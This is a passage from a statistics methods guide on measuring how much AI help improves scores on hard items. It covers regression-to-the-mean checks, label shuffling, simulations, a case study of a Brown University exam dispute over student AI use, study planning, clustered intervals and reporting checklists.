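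*Many continuous variables should be analyzed using the relative scale* (Hemilä and Friedrich, 2019) applies this check to trials of inhalers for people whose airways narrow during exercise. The inhalers seemed to help most in people who did worst on a placebo, with a slope of −0.691. Luck on the placebo test could have caused some of that. But 45 participants had taken two placebo tests, and comparing one with the other gave a slope of −0.153. Regression to the mean could therefore explain less than a quarter of the pattern.

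If there are no extra control answers, the evaluator can sort the questions by three of the original five answers, then use one of the remaining two as the control and the other as a pretend treatment. In the example, this check has a standard error of about 5 points, so it would reveal a 15-point artefact but could easily miss a 5-point one. Like a fresh control run, it also can't reveal whether different questions are hard for the two models.

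Shuffling labels needs no extra data. For each question, the evaluator pools the control and treated answers, relabels them at random and repeats the whole analysis, including the sorting into strata. A thousand shuffles show the range of lifts to expect if the treatment had no effect. In a study that assigned people to conditions, the evaluator should shuffle labels between people, keeping each person's answers together, because one person's answers tend to be correlated.

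The check detects different things depending on what the evaluator shuffles. Cacioli shuffled the version labels in the comparisons of small models, apparently by swapping all ten of a question's answers as a block. Of the 560 questions that reliably changed between the Qwen versions, 306 improved, just above the 299 that marked the top 5% of shuffles. The 254 declines were well within the shuffled range. A block swap preserves the size of each question's change and randomises only its direction, so 560 coin tosses would give almost the same threshold. The check therefore tests whether improvements outnumber declines by more than chance. An evaluator has to shuffle individual answers to test whether the changes themselves exceed noise.

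The evaluator can also simulate the artefacts alone, by generating data with realistic difficulty, noise and score limits but no treatment effect. For the 200 questions, such simulations would usually produce a lift of 11 to 20 points on the questions that scored zero. The naive estimate of 32.3 points is well above that range, so the help must have had some effect, although 32.3 is a bad estimate of its size.

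### The Brown University exam

*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) uses simulation to examine a public dispute. In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, gave 86 students a take-home midterm and later a supervised final. The 59 who finished the course averaged 95.7 on the midterm and 48.8 on the final. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI without permission. Others attributed the drop to anxiety, a harder final, regression to the mean or the ceiling on the midterm, where 23 of the 59 had perfect scores.

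Any of these causes could lower the averages, so Topaz and Bahl looked instead at whether the same students did well on both exams. They simulated classes in which each score was a student's lasting ability plus luck, cut off at 0 and 100. The reliability before the cut-off was 0.75. They added 20 points to the midterm for the take-home format and took 18 off the final for difficulty and anxiety. They also removed 27 students to match those who had left.

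Every simulated class therefore included regression to the mean and the ceiling. The simulated correlation between the two exams was still 0.59 on average, and the models generally predicted values between 0.4 and 0.7, but the real correlation was 0.06. The standard deviation of the real individual changes was 22.8 points, about twice what the simulations predicted.

Topaz and Bahl then adjusted the simulations to match both class averages, however large a drop that required, to favor the innocent explanations as much as possible. Across a wide range of assumptions, no simulated class matched both the low correlation and the wide spread of changes if the exams' reliability was above 0.47. Matches became common only when luck accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in scores.

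This is good evidence that ordinary measurement artefacts did not produce the pattern, but it doesn't show that AI did. A final that tested different skills from the midterm could also make the scores unrelated. When Topaz and Bahl simulated two exams that measured unrelated abilities, with no cheating, 41% of the simulated classes were at least as extreme as the real one on both measures. Copying between students could have a similar effect.

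The scores also can't show who cheated or how many students did. A model that mixed linked and unlinked pairs of scores gave 96.5% of its weight to unlinked pairs, but that weight is not a share of students. In simulations without any cheating, the average weight ranged from 16% to 85%, depending on the assumptions. The data also omit the 27 students who left, and the exam scores may still be weakly linked. A test that shuffled the scores found no significant association (p = 0.65), but with 59 students it would detect a recorded correlation of about 0.16 only 23% of the time.

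### Planning the study

The standard error of the average lift is the square root of

(variance of lift between items + control noise / control answers per item + treated noise / treated answers per item) / number of items

An evaluator who can collect 1,000 control answers and 1,000 treated answers could use 200 questions with five answers per condition or 1,000 questions with one. In the running example, both plans have a standard error of about 2.0 points because the lift varies little between questions. If the lift had a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, the standard error would be 2.9 points with 200 questions and 2.2 with 1,000.

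More items are therefore at least as good as more answers for measuring the overall lift. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for evaluations that use AI graders. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves, under a simple model of scores, that one model's average is most precise when each answer is to a different item, and that the difference between two models is most precise when both answer the same items. The evaluator should then analyse the difference on each item, as Wang recommends. In the example, this pairing reduces the standard error from 2.4 to 2.0 points without any extra data.

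An evaluator who plans to sort questions by control score needs several answers to each question. *Position* (2025) recommends testing at least three versions of each question, which is enough to estimate how much results vary, and then spending the rest of the budget on more questions. If the strata come from an outside measure of difficulty, such as the time a skilled person needs, one answer per question is enough.

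Comparing lift between strata takes far more data than measuring it in one of them. In the example, questions that scored 0 out of 3 gain 16.4 points and the others gain 13.8. With a single split, the 2.6-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, and an evaluator would need roughly 6,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. Most studies with a few hundred items can show that help works on hard questions, but not that it works better on them than on the rest.

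#### Intervals for repeated items and people

Five answers to the same question carry less information than answers to five different questions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that standard errors that ignore how answers are grouped can be too small by a factor of three or more. One remedy is to resample whole questions, keeping all of a question's answers together. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI agents that look up documents, computed its confidence intervals from 10,000 such resamples. Each resample should also sort the questions into strata again, because the choice of strata adds uncertainty that Abadie and colleagues say researchers usually ignore.

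In human studies, each person answers several questions and each question is answered by several people. If the benefit of AI varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the estimated average benefit from ten participants has a standard error of at least 4.7 points, however many questions they answer. A model with separate random effects for people and questions can account for both sources of variation. When such a model failed to fit, Zhang and colleagues used ordinary regression with a separate term for each question and standard errors grouped by participant. With few participants, these grouped standard errors need a small-sample correction.

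The right interval also depends on whether the claim is about those 200 questions or about hard biology questions in general. The choice of questions adds uncertainty only to the general claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents. The report shows how mixed models can also estimate item difficulty and separate the sources of variation.

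#### Fixing the strata in advance

Before collecting treated answers, the evaluator should write down the measure of difficulty, the cutoffs, the number of sorting answers and the scale for lift. Otherwise the evaluator could easily try several definitions of "hard" and report the one with the most striking result. With five independent definitions and no real difference between strata, there is a 23% chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the 5% level. If a pilot shows that the planned cutoff leaves too few items in a stratum, the evaluator can change the cutoff at that point, using only the pilot data.

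### What to report

Authors should report the following, and readers can look for the same details in a published claim:

- how the evaluator defined the hard subset, and whether the definition came before the treated results
- which control answers sorted the cases and which measured the lift, with an estimate of the selection artefact if these overlap
- the number of items and people in each stratum, and the number of answers per item in each condition
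- the control and treated scores in each stratum, with the share at the floor and ceiling
- the scale used for lift, and whether another scale reverses the comparison
- the lift in every stratum and the difference between strata, with intervals that allow for repeated items and people
- the result of running the same analysis on two sets of control answers
- the item-level results, so that others can sort the cases differently
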